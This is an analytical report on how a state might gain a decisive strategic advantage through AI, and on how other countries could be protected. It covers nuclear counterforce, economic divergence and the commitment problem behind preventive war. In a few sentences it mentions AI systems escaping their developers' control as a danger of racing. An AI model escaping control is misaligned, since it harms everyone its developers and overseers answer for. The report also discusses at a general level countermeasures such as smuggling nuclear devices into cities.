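# Protecting other countries if one state gains a decisive strategic advantage through AI

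## Decisive strategic advantage and the countries that would lack it

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is a lead so large that its holder can get the outcomes it wants over the opposition of all others and keep that position indefinitely. No state has ever had one. Some analysts expect that artificial intelligence could give one to whichever country first builds systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. In late 2026 the most likely candidate is the United States, followed by China, with every other country far behind both. Nearly two hundred governments therefore face the question of what would stop a country with a DSA from treating them however it liked.

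To protect other countries, researchers have proposed promises, inspections, technical limits on AI systems, shares in the income from AI, and joint control of AI. Weaker countries also have some leverage. Most of these arrangements could work tolerably between states that need things from each other, but it is much less clear that they would survive once the leading state (the one ahead in AI) stopped needing anyone's consent. The dispute over whether a state can reach that position at all is mostly about nuclear weapons.

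### What makes an advantage decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term "decisive strategic advantage" (DSA) into the AI debate with *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means an advantage sufficient for complete world domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its adversaries, defines a DSA as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to sustain that position indefinitely. The definition comes from forthcoming work by Coates, who thinks that sole possession of powerful AI would probably not produce a DSA.

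Pimpale gives a more purely military definition in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* A state has a DSA if it can disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without receiving unacceptable damage in return. This would include a state that could disarm its rivals this summer but not next summer. Under Patell and Guest's definition, that state would have a DSA only if it used its advantage while it lasted.

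A DSA is an ability, and a state may have it without using it. Bostrom uses a separate word, "singleton", for a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A dominant state (one with a DSA) could in principle choose not to form a singleton, and every scheme that relies on its promises or self-restraint to protect weaker countries depends on that possibility.

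Neither a lead in AI nor economic primacy is in itself a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). American companies had the best public models throughout 2026, but this did not let the United States get its way with China. The political scientist James Fearon uses North Korea to show the limits of economic primacy in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has far more wealth and warheads, but these have not given it any noticeable ability to make the Kim regime stop building weapons.

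The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 came closer to a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), but it did not prevent the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, and it ended with the Soviet test of 1949. Optimists see the period as evidence that a dominant state can restrain itself. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an interview with two foreign-policy analysts, says that ethical, political and normative constraints kept the United States from conquering the world in those years. This is only weak evidence for restraint, because the early American stockpile was small and a war with the Soviet Union would have been long and bloody even with a monopoly, whereas a state with a real DSA would face neither obstacle.

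### From a research lead to dominance

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the route to dominance from statements by people who believe in it. They include Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, and Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025).

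The route to a decisive strategic advantage starts inside the AI companies. At some point AI systems do most or all AI research, so the number and ability of human researchers no longer limit its pace. Better systems then build still better ones. If chips or energy run short, AI also speeds up the design and production of chips. The argument is that under these conditions, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow.

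This last claim is true of capability but not necessarily of time. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and crossing some threshold doubles a country's pace of research. In the six months before the follower crosses the same threshold, the leader makes a further year's worth of progress at the old pace. The follower is still six months behind in time, but the gap in capability has doubled. With a sharper acceleration, a six-month lead could mean an enormous gap in capability, which is what Aschenbrenner has in mind when he suggests that a lead of "mere months" might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.

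The calendar gap itself would widen only if something further happened, such as the follower running out of computing capacity or the leader interfering with it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American policy institute IAPS, raises the second possibility. A state with a large enough lead could use its AI to interfere with an adversary's AI development while building up an economic, then industrial, and eventually military advantage.

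Amadori and colleagues list the ways believers expect a state to turn AI into power: new weapons of mass destruction, defences against existing ones, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, coordinated drone swarms, and machines that make battlefield information untrustworthy. Automated industry matters as much as any single weapon, because weapons have to be produced in very large numbers. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories making thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a nation with sole possession of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

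Finally, the leader uses its position, by threat or by force, to shut down everyone else's AI programmes. Accounts of the route often pass over this step quickly, but without it the others eventually catch up, and the advantage does not last "indefinitely", as the definition requires. The whole route also assumes that the leader keeps control of its own systems. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, count the loss of that control among the three great dangers of racing. If it happened, the dominant party would not be a state.

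### What it would take to dominate a nuclear power

Against a country with nuclear weapons, faster research and a larger economy are not enough. Patell and Guest state the condition that matters most: the expected harm from retaliation has to fall below an unacceptably disastrous level. A game-theoretic paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), contains a formula that makes the condition easier to think about. Let $\pi$ be the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can fire back, $D$ the damage if the strike fails, and $I$ the cost of making the attempt. Striking pays only when the prize is worth more than

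$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

If $D$ is 100 and $I$ is 1, the prize must be worth more than 102 at even odds of success, which is more than the loss from the nuclear war. At 95 percent it need only exceed about 6, and at 99 percent about 2. As the probability of success, $\pi$, approaches zero, the threshold rises without limit. A secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, keeps $\pi$ near zero.

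Raising $\pi$ is harder than it looks, because destroying most of an arsenal does not count as success. Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that if just 5 percent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal survived, it could still do vast damage to the United States. If a rival has 300 launchers and the attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each one, fifteen survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about one in five million. Even at 99.9 percent per launcher, the chance that at least one survives is roughly one in four.

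An advocate of decisive leads should challenge the independence assumption. A cyberattack that disabled the whole command network would affect all 300 launchers through a single point of failure, so the multiplication would no longer apply. Some states have also prepared for this, with systems designed to launch a retaliatory strike even after their command networks go down.

The game-theoretic paper reaches a gloomier conclusion about AI than its formula suggests. It argues that no credible second strike exists in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches humans at most tasks), because whoever first builds an AGI that obeys them dominates the other side in every domain. But this dominance is an assumption of the model, and the conclusion follows directly from it. If the loser's submarines remain at sea and can fire, the formula above still applies.

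To disarm a nuclear-armed rival, the leader would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, airborne bombers and buried stores at nearly the same time, or stop nearly every warhead however it arrived. It would also have to know beforehand that the attempt would work. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could make a disarming strike feasible, after more than sixty years in which no nuclear power could disarm a rival without provoking devastating retaliation. A February 2026 paper by OpenAI describes one way this might start. In its scenario, AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. The United States is planning twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last of them first deployed, the science of finding submarines would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of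 that boat's service life. The tenfold speedup is an assumption, not a forecast, but the mismatch between the pace of procurement and the pace of research is real enough.

### Countermeasures and gradual progress

Fearon thinks that none of this will undo the nuclear revolution, partly because there are things no intelligence can do, however great. An AI cannot predict a line of attack that a general chooses by tossing a coin in private. Nor can it reliably estimate the odds of an operation that needs many thousands of uncertain steps to go right and that nobody can test in advance. A leader considering a disarming strike would have no way to check the simulation or the AI's confident estimate.

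Fearon also describes how the weaker side could respond. Decoys are cheap. Crews can load targeting data before launch, behind an air gap, so that the missile needs no further contact. A state worried that its missile submarines could be detected at sea could put them in a lake such as Superior, Baikal or Qinghai. If missile defence became nearly perfect, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the adversary's cities along existing drug routes. Russia has worked on an autonomous nuclear torpedo called Poseidon, apparently because it worries about American missile defences. The attacker would need to counter all of these measures, most of which require no advanced AI.

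Fearon allows some exceptions to his argument. Highly effective mind control of the people who run an arsenal would defeat it, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be anyone's main worry. Marginal improvements in first-strike capability are also possible, and the scramble to offset them could itself be dangerous. One way to offset them would be to hide bombs in foreign cities, which few people would consider stabilising.

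Fearon's argument is weakest on timing, because it depends on how long countermeasures take. New submarines and missiles take years to build, and Fearon concedes, when discussing conventional missile forces, that lags and speed of implementation could matter. If a six-month lead came to equal a decade of weapons research, a rival might know exactly what to do and still not finish in time. But the leader also needs time to manufacture, test and deploy its weapons, and the rival can watch this happen. On the available evidence, Fearon's position on well-prepared nuclear powers is the stronger one.

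That conclusion covers only the nine countries that have nuclear weapons. Fearon expects AI to make conventional forces better at taking or defending territory, and the first state to use it might be able to seize land from countries without nuclear weapons that it could not have taken before. The leading state would not need a decisive strategic advantage to overpower such a country, and in many cases it could already do so without AI.

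In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (February 2026), Michael Mazarr of RAND disputes an earlier step in this argument. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge "from a thousand incremental steps", unevenly across fields and by several technical paths. Many advantages would take years to become tangible, Mazarr argues, because discoveries must be validated and goods must be manufactured. Some fields, such as biology and strategic decision-making, are too complex and too subject to chance for more intelligence to bring proportionate gains. If this is right, no single moment would give one state the chance to impose hegemony. Mazarr therefore prefers mutual restraint and resilience to proposals under which rivals would threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects.

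Gradual progress gives other states valuable time to react, but it could still end in dominance. A state could make small gains each month, in one field after another, with none alarming enough to provoke resistance, and still end up far ahead in all of them. Mazarr's strategy includes continued investment to keep the United States from falling decisively behind, which suggests that this could happen. Mazarr also accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and that a single profound threshold, if one appeared, would change the situation.

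### The leads of late 2026

The best evidence on the first step of the route came in November 2026 from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, a leading American AI company, gave it unusual access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the findings at length. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (computing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres) was not the cause. It attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of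 AI in research. It also saw no significant bottleneck for the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that finding.

The assessment has gaps. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real gain, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In polls, staff estimated individual productivity at up to twelve times the normal level, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. People still run the research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had concluded AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

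This is an early stage of the acceleration that believers in decisive leads predicted. It fits poorly with the slower timetable that Mazarr thought probable in February, but is fairly consistent with Mazarr's expectation that gains would be uneven. The measured gains are in tasks with clear right answers, and nobody has a comparable measure for submarine detection or factory construction.

The hardware gap between the two leading states, the United States and China, is very wide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database the research group compiles from satellite images and permits, puts Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of China's largest sites, though it may not be the largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents (the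 H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit), rising to 141,000 in early 2028. The record capacity for a single site worldwide is growing faster, having doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to another Epoch AI count. China's main constraint is chips rather than electricity. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's, and that Epoch AI does not expect the gap to close this decade.

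China is much closer to the United States in the quality of its AI models than in computing power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States has about sixteen times China's compute for training AI, while the best Chinese models trail by about six and a half months. One reason is distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Another is that China gets some of its compute from abroad. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites the same institute's figures that remote access to chips abroad supplies nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth. American rules that took effect in November 2026 target this remote access.

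So far, a sixteenfold advantage in the main physical input has produced a lead of half a year. This counts against the theory that leads compound, but perhaps only for now. Followers can distil only from models they can access, and the acceleration that METR measured shows up most clearly in models that Anthropic had not released. If the leading companies withheld their best systems for longer, the published gap would understate the true one, and followers could not narrow it by distilling those systems in the meantime. Espionage would still be possible, and Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect it to make any advantage short-lived.

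These leads belong to companies, which is a further complication. Patell and Guest reply that the American government can buy what the companies make, and that foreign governments may assume close ties whether or not they exist. For example, Chinese military researchers treated the Go-playing program AlphaGo as an extension of American state power, though it was built by DeepMind, a company based in London. There is also no agreed figure for a sufficient lead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and none seemed to have a clear answer.

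### Three kinds of lagging country

A lagging country is any country without a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), which currently means every country. For the purpose of protection, lagging countries fall into three groups that differ in what they fear and what they can offer.

As long as its arsenal works, a nuclear-armed rival, China above all and then Russia, doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill for protection. It fears that its second strike will stop working, or that it might already have stopped without anyone being able to tell. The underlying fear is of what Patell and Guest call trampling, the use of a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival. Such a rival also has the most to bargain with. It can hold back from preventive war, an attack now to stop a competitor from becoming too strong later, and it can accept limits on its own AI programme in return for limits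 on the leader's. Fearon adds that Washington and Beijing share an interest in keeping AI-designed weapons away from terrorists.

A middle power has economic or diplomatic weight but no frontier AI developer. Japan, India, France and Canada are examples, some allied to the leading state and some not. They usually have more immediate fears than invasion. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a world in which self-improving AI widens the gap until middle powers can never catch up, and in which technology companies could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. Allies may also worry that a dominant state might no longer need them. Middle powers hope to offer part of the AI supply chain, whether chips, data centres, energy or talent. These are very valuable while the leader is still building,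 and less so once it can supply its own. France and India also have nuclear weapons, which may protect them from conquest but don't guarantee them access to anyone's models.

Poorer countries share the fear of losing access and have less to bargain with. Segal doubts that control over their own AI is realistic even for middle powers, "much less developing economies". A poorer country may have minerals, sites for data centres, a growing market or a vote in international bodies, and it can bargain with these while Washington and Beijing compete for them. If one of the two won outright, that competition would end. The country could then suffer badly without anyone attacking it, because the dominant state would have no reason to include it.

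## What counts as harm to a lagging country

A dominant state could seriously harm a country without threatening its survival. The country could keep its borders and its government and still lose its main export industry, control over the software that runs its hospitals, or the ability to refuse a demand. Patell and Guest's term "trampling" covers only threats to survival, so a promise not to trample would not prevent these losses. Some of them look like harms only under certain comparisons, so people who agree on every fact about a country may still disagree about whether dominance has made it worse off.

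### The kinds of harm

The gravest harm is for a people to be destroyed or lose self-government, whether through conquest, mass killing or a puppet regime. A people can also lose self-government while their state stays intact. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda et al., 2024) argues that very capable AI could make authoritarian rule in poorer countries more repressive and longer-lasting. If a dominant state sold surveillance tools to a friendly dictator, a non-aggression pact between the two countries would mostly protect the dictator.

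Coercion short of force means making a country comply by threatening something other than an attack, such as a tariff or the loss of a service. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, warn that a powerful state can also win compliance by offering AI resources in return for policies that run against the recipient's interests.

Economic displacement can occur without hostile intent. Abungu and colleagues describe how it could happen in countries that have grown by exporting the products of cheap labour. AI first replaces online work, such as IT services and telemarketing, that companies in rich countries had moved abroad. As robots improve, they replace factory work too. The companies bring production home, and the poorer countries earn less from exports.

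A country is dependent when it relies on technology that it does not control and cannot easily replace. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing the use of AI, points out that most countries must rent advanced chips from the few countries that host them, and that those few also decide how to tax the chips. Schellekens (2025), chief economist for Asia and the Pacific at the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), adds in the presentation *The Next Great Divergence* that governments with weak regulators may come to rely on foreign systems they cannot audit.

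Exclusion, in which a country gets little or nothing from AI, is nearly the reverse of dependence. Cheap access to foreign models reduces exclusion but deepens dependence. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on advanced AI and the Global South, argues that adopting earlier technologies often reinforced dependency there.

Countries could be harmed before any state has a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues note that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states could each enter a war expecting to win. A government that feared a disarming strike, even wrongly, could be quick to fire in a crisis. A state losing ground might hand launch decisions to a machine. Fallout from such a war would reach countries that had no part in the race, and so would an AI system that escaped its developers' control. No promise about how the winner will behave can make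 up for this harm, but such a promise might make war less likely if a frightened rival believed it.

A milder version of the same problem could arise in the bond market. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), point out that if investors come to expect transformative AI, real interest rates could rise before productivity does. Heavily indebted governments would then pay more interest on their debts before gaining anything from AI. So far, interest rates offer little evidence that investors expect transformative AI.

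### Three baselines

Suppose world output is 100 and the leading state produces 25 of it, about the current American share. Its economy then grows 30 percent a year for ten years, while the rest of the world grows 2 percent a year. No large economy has ever grown that fast for a decade, but I exaggerate the rate to make the effect clear. The leader's output rises from 25 to 345, and everyone else's rises from 75 to 91. The rest of the world is 22 percent richer, but its share of world output has fallen from 75 percent to about 21 percent.

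Whether that is harm depends on the comparison:

| Compared with | The rest would have | They actually have | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their position before | 75 | 91 | 22% better off |
| No dominant state, and growth of 3% a year | 101 | 91 | 9% worse off |
| No dominant state, and growth of 1% a year | 83 | 91 | 10% better off |
| A fair share, taken to be the old 75% | 327 | 91 | 72% worse off |

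A country's position before another state gained its advantage is the easiest baseline to check, since statistics on it exist. But it is a lenient baseline, because economies usually grow anyway. A dominant state could take most of a country's growth for decades and still leave it richer than it started. Whether a country counts as harmed also depends on what one measures. In the example, the leader's economy goes from a third of the others' combined size to nearly four times that size. If military budgets keep pace with output, the others end up richer but much less able to defend themselves.

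Comparison with a world in which no state became dominant is closer to what people ordinarily mean by causing harm. But nobody can observe that world, and it could have taken several forms. AI might have spread among many suppliers, progress might have been slower everywhere, or the race might have ended in a war. An American ally might feel that the realistic alternative to American dominance was Chinese dominance, which is a different comparison. The two middle rows of the table differ only in an assumed growth rate, and that is enough to turn a loss into a gain. A dominant state defending its record would naturally choose the assumption that made it look better.

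Measuring harm against a fair share requires a theory of fairness. Keeping the old proportions would give the other countries 327. Dividing output by population would give them about 418 if the leader were the United States, which has roughly 4 percent of the world's people. The leader would object that its companies took the risks and built the systems. A fair-share baseline also makes almost any rapid lead count as a harm, even one that left every other country safe and much better off.

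Protections are best judged by whether they leave every country at least as rich, as safe and as able to govern itself as it was before one state gained the advantage. Outsiders can verify most of this, and governments with very different ideas of justice could accept it. The standard offers little guidance on how to divide the gains, and claims about fair shares belong to that question.

### Four difficult cases

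If a dominant state disabled a rival's nuclear arsenal overnight with a cyberattack and then left the country alone, it would still have harmed that country. Nobody would have died and incomes would be unchanged, but the country could no longer back up its refusals. It would therefore fall below the floor on self-government even if the dominant state never gave it an order. Rendall and colleagues describe a decisive advantage as a possible move from anarchy to hierarchy among states, and disabling the arsenal would be such a move.

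The best defence of the disarmament compares it with what would have happened otherwise. If there had been a 1 percent chance of nuclear war each year, the chance over fifty years would be about 39 percent, and the people of the disarmed country would be among the likely victims. This argument is serious, but it holds only if the dominant state behaves decently for those fifty years, and the disarmed country can no longer make it do so.

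Cheap AI services that destroy an export industry are hard to classify as a harm. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* says that countries relying on call centres and back-office work already face growing pressure from automation. Suppose such work brings in 6 percent of a country's income, and its workers can find other jobs only at half the pay. Losing the work then costs the country 3 percent of its income. If the same AI raises output in the rest of the economy by 4 percent, the country gains slightly overall, while the displaced workers lose half their earnings. Both effects would also have occurred with five competing AI suppliers in five countries, so dominance did not cause the loss. The case would be different if the leading state had subsidised the service to ruin the local industry and then raised the price.

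A country may also be safe from its neighbours but unable to refuse its protector. It could be richer and more secure than ever before, and notice the loss only when it wants something the protector does not, such as trading with a rival or closing a military base. Political philosophers in the republican tradition call this domination, meaning subjection to a power that could interfere at will, whether or not it does. An ordinary alliance can be just as unequal in strength, but the weaker ally can leave and accept the consequences. A protectorate of this kind cannot leave, so its position counts as harm even while the protector treats it well.

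The last case is a country that the dominant state merely does not help. Suppose the leader's AI designs a cheap malaria vaccine and the leader keeps it at home. The country is no worse off than before, and many people would say that failing to benefit someone is not the same as harming them. That defence weakens if the leader got its position by shutting down everyone else's AI programmes, which is the last step on the usual route to dominance. Another country might otherwise have developed the same vaccine and sold it, so the leader is responsible for more than refusing to help.

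### How far AI may widen the gap

The Center for Global Development, a research institute, says that poorer countries have been catching up economically with richer ones since 2000, and that the uneven spread of AI is a threat to that trend.

The most detailed estimate comes from Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper. They start from the productivity gain $g_b$ that AI brings to a benchmark country $b$ and scale it for each other region $i$:

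$$g_i = \frac{P_i E_i}{P_b E_b} \times A_i \times g_b$$

Exposure, $E$, is the share of employment in occupations where AI can do or assist with much of the work. Preparedness, $P$, is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Low-income countries score less than half as high on it as the United States. Access, $A$, is 1 if a region can get the technology freely. The results go into a model of the world economy that adds investment, trade and government policy.

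If everyone has free access to AI and it raises American productivity by 4.3 percent over ten years, American output ends 5.4 percent higher than it would without AI. China gains 3.5 percent and low-income countries 2.7 percent. If American productivity rises by only 1.5 percent, the gains fall to 1.8, 1.2 and 0.9 percent. The gap widens because poorer countries have more farm and manual work, which this kind of AI affects less, and are less ready to use AI where it would help.

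Cerutti and colleagues then cut $A$ to 0.5 for emerging and low-income countries other than China, to represent export restrictions. Those countries' gains fall by about one percentage point on average, and the effect on the United States becomes more than three times the effect on low-income countries. Raising each poorer country's preparedness to that of the best-prepared country in its group narrows the gap but does not close it.

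These losses are only relative, because every region ends up with more output than it would have had without AI. The shares also barely change. Applying the larger gains to the paper's figures for each region's size raises the American share of world output from 25.1 percent to about 25.4 percent, compared with a rise from 25 to 79 percent in the 30 percent growth example. The paper estimates the effect of AI as a fairly ordinary technology, so its results are not evidence for or against a decisive advantage. The model also excludes unemployment and foreign ownership, so it doesn't count what an AI leader could earn from other countries' growth by owning the companies they buy from.

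The finding that advanced economies might gain more than twice as much as poor ones is widely cited. Barhoumi and colleagues repeat it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes what appears to be the same figure to a single study, but neither adds independent evidence.

Barhoumi and colleagues also consider more capable AI. In December 2025 the IMF gathered about fifty staff, outside economists and AI experts, and asked them to assume that by the early 2030s AI could do a wide range of cognitive and manual tasks. One group of scenarios had slow, uneven adoption, and the other had very rapid adoption. Participants expected poorer countries to gain in both, but less than rich ones. With rapid adoption, they expected manufacturing to return to advanced economies and capital to leave countries without reliable energy or clear rules. These were informed guesses from a structured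 exercise, which produced no growth figures.

UNDP's numbers are larger and harder to interpret. Its 2025 press release *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* says that AI could add around 2 percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific. Cerutti and colleagues found gains of about 0.3 points a year for China and emerging Asia. These estimates differ by more than a factor of five, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. UNDP's case for divergence rests mainly on unequal starting points. According to the summary of its report *The Next Great Divergence*, two in three people in some high-income economies already use AI tools, against about 5 percent in many low-income countries. Anthropic (2025) found that use of its own models also rises with national income. Singapore's use, for example, was 4.6 times what would be expected from its population.

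### Will markets spread the benefits anyway?

The opposing view is that lagging countries will get most of what they need from AI by buying it, as they bought mobile phones. Dennis and colleagues list this as an objection to their own subject, because deliberate sharing may be redundant if market forces spread AI quickly. Software spreads more easily than machinery, developing countries are growing markets, and the main chatbots were already on sale in most of the world by early 2025.

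Rapid adoption and falling prices support them. The World Bank estimates that steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the cost of running some frontier models has fallen by more than 99 percent.

The effects on work may favour poorer countries too. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) puts 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation by generative AI, against 14.2 percent in high-income countries. The shares of jobs that AI could make meaningfully more productive are similar, at 16.2 and 18.7 percent. A country short of doctors or agricultural advisers gains more from a cheap substitute than a country with plenty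 of both. Demand for AI is also lifting economies in the technology supply chain, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026*.

This evidence is good for middle-income countries but much thinner for the poorest. Of the 25 low-income countries, only Rwanda had published a national AI strategy by mid-2026. The arrival of a technology also doesn't guarantee that a country benefits from it. Schellekens, drawing on work by the economists Comin and Mestieri, distinguishes the delay before a technology reaches a country from the gap in how much people there use it. A technology counts as having arrived once a few people in the capital use it, so it can reach every country while incomes continue to diverge.

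A more basic weakness is that markets spread AI only while companies want foreign customers and their governments let them sell. Free models that anyone can download offer some protection, but the World Bank finds that the share of notable new models released openly has fallen steadily since 2020. Governments can also cut off foreign access to AI models, as the June 2026 order did. In the growth example, the rest of the world's share of the world economy falls from three quarters to a fifth over the decade. Losing those customers would be ruinous for the leader at the start but bearable at the end, when they would need its products far more.

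## Why a dominant state's promises are hard to believe

The easiest protection for a leading state to offer other countries is a promise not to harm them if it becomes dominant. Such a promise is hard to believe because the leader makes it while other countries can still hurt it, but has to keep it when they no longer can. Political scientists studied this problem long before anyone applied it to AI, mostly to explain why governments fight wars that leave both sides worse off.

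### The commitment problem

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so there should always be some peaceful division that both prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two reasons why rational governments may still fail to reach one. They may hide their true strength and determination, because bluffing helps them bargain. Or they may find a division that suits both but be unable to trust each other to keep to it, which Fearon calls a commitment problem. The kind of commitment problem that leads to preventive war matters most here.

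Suppose one of two states is about to become much stronger. Its rival would accept the present division of territory and influence if that division could last. But the rising state will be able to demand more later, no court can enforce its earlier promises, and the rival will have to give way. The rival therefore has to choose between a war now, which it might win, and a peace on worsening terms. It may choose war even if it is sure the rising state would never attack.

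This problem can arise even when neither state is mistaken or unusually greedy. In Fearon's model, both governments understand each other's motives perfectly and want to avoid the costs of war. Fearon's main example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but the promise would have been worthless, because a stronger Russia would have pressed its advantage there whatever its wider ambitions. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. But the fear did make them more willing to risk war.

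In Powell (2006), *War as a Commitment Problem*, the danger comes from shifts in power that are both large and fast. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can keep its rival content with concessions along the way. If it shifts quickly, no concession that the rising state can make today, or credibly promise for tomorrow, is large enough. Let $\Delta$ be the coming increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war, and $d$ the share of the prize that a war would destroy. If both states care enough about the future, the rival fights now when

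$$\Delta(1-d) > d$$

If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the rival fights once it expects the leader's chance of winning to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, that chance would have to rise by more than 100 points, which is impossible.

Powell's formula is less reassuring about nuclear powers than it sounds, because it assumes that a later war would be as destructive as a war now. A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is largely the ability to fight that later war with little damage. If the dominant state could win without damage, it could leave its rival with nothing. The rival would then gain by fighting now, even if it had only a 50 percent chance of winning and the war destroyed 90 percent of the prize. It might still hold back if it thought the war would be worse than subjugation, which is quite plausible for a nuclear war.

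Countries often keep promises because they expect to deal with each other again. Fearon illustrates where this fails with two gunslingers, each of whom would like to shoot the other in the back. Both would prefer peace to a gunfight, but "cooperate until the other side cheats" is a useless rule for someone who will be dead after the first betrayal. A country that a dominant state could destroy or permanently subdue is in much the same position.

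*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two reasons for war to the period before one state gets superintelligence, and treats the commitment problem as the more dangerous one. Experts disagree widely about how likely such a war is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. They place Burdette and colleagues, who think AI probably won't cause the next big war, at the low end.

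### A model of promises made before dominance

Patell and Guest model the problem as a game between a leading state and a rival. Chance makes the leader either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader then gives up $m$ to signal restraint. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. If it does, each side loses $c$ and the game ends. If it waits, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it.

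A restrained leader gains nothing by dominating the rival, while an aggressive one gains $V_D$. The rival loses $V_B$ if the leader dominates it. Patell and Guest assume that $V_B$ is greater than the cost of war, $c$, since otherwise the rival would have no reason to fight. Peace without domination counts as zero for both sides. For illustration, let $V_D$ and $V_B$ both be 100 and let $c$ be 20.

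What a signal can achieve depends on when the leader pays for it, and on whether the payment depends on how the leader behaves later. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, used these two distinctions to sort signals into four kinds:

- **Tying hands** costs nothing unless the leader breaks its word. A public pledge is the usual example.
- **Sunk costs** are payments that the leader makes now and never recovers, as if it burned money in public.
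- **Installment costs** fall due later, however the leader behaves. Quek's example is the upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's territory, which he estimates at about 260 million dollars a year for a NATO base.
- **Reducible costs** are payments that the leader makes now and can recover by keeping its word. Assets that a third party holds in escrow would work this way.

The table shows what an aggressive leader gets in each case. The last column shows the temptation to dominate, which is what the leader gets by dominating minus what it gets by holding back.

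| Signal | Rival attacks | Leader dominates | Leader holds back | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | $-c$ | $V_D - m$ | $0$ | $V_D - m$ |
| Sunk costs | $-c - m$ | $V_D - m$ | $-m$ | $V_D$ |
| Installment costs | $-c$ | $V_D - m$ | $-m$ | $V_D$ |
| Reducible costs | $-c - m$ | $V_D - m$ | $0$ | $V_D - m$ |

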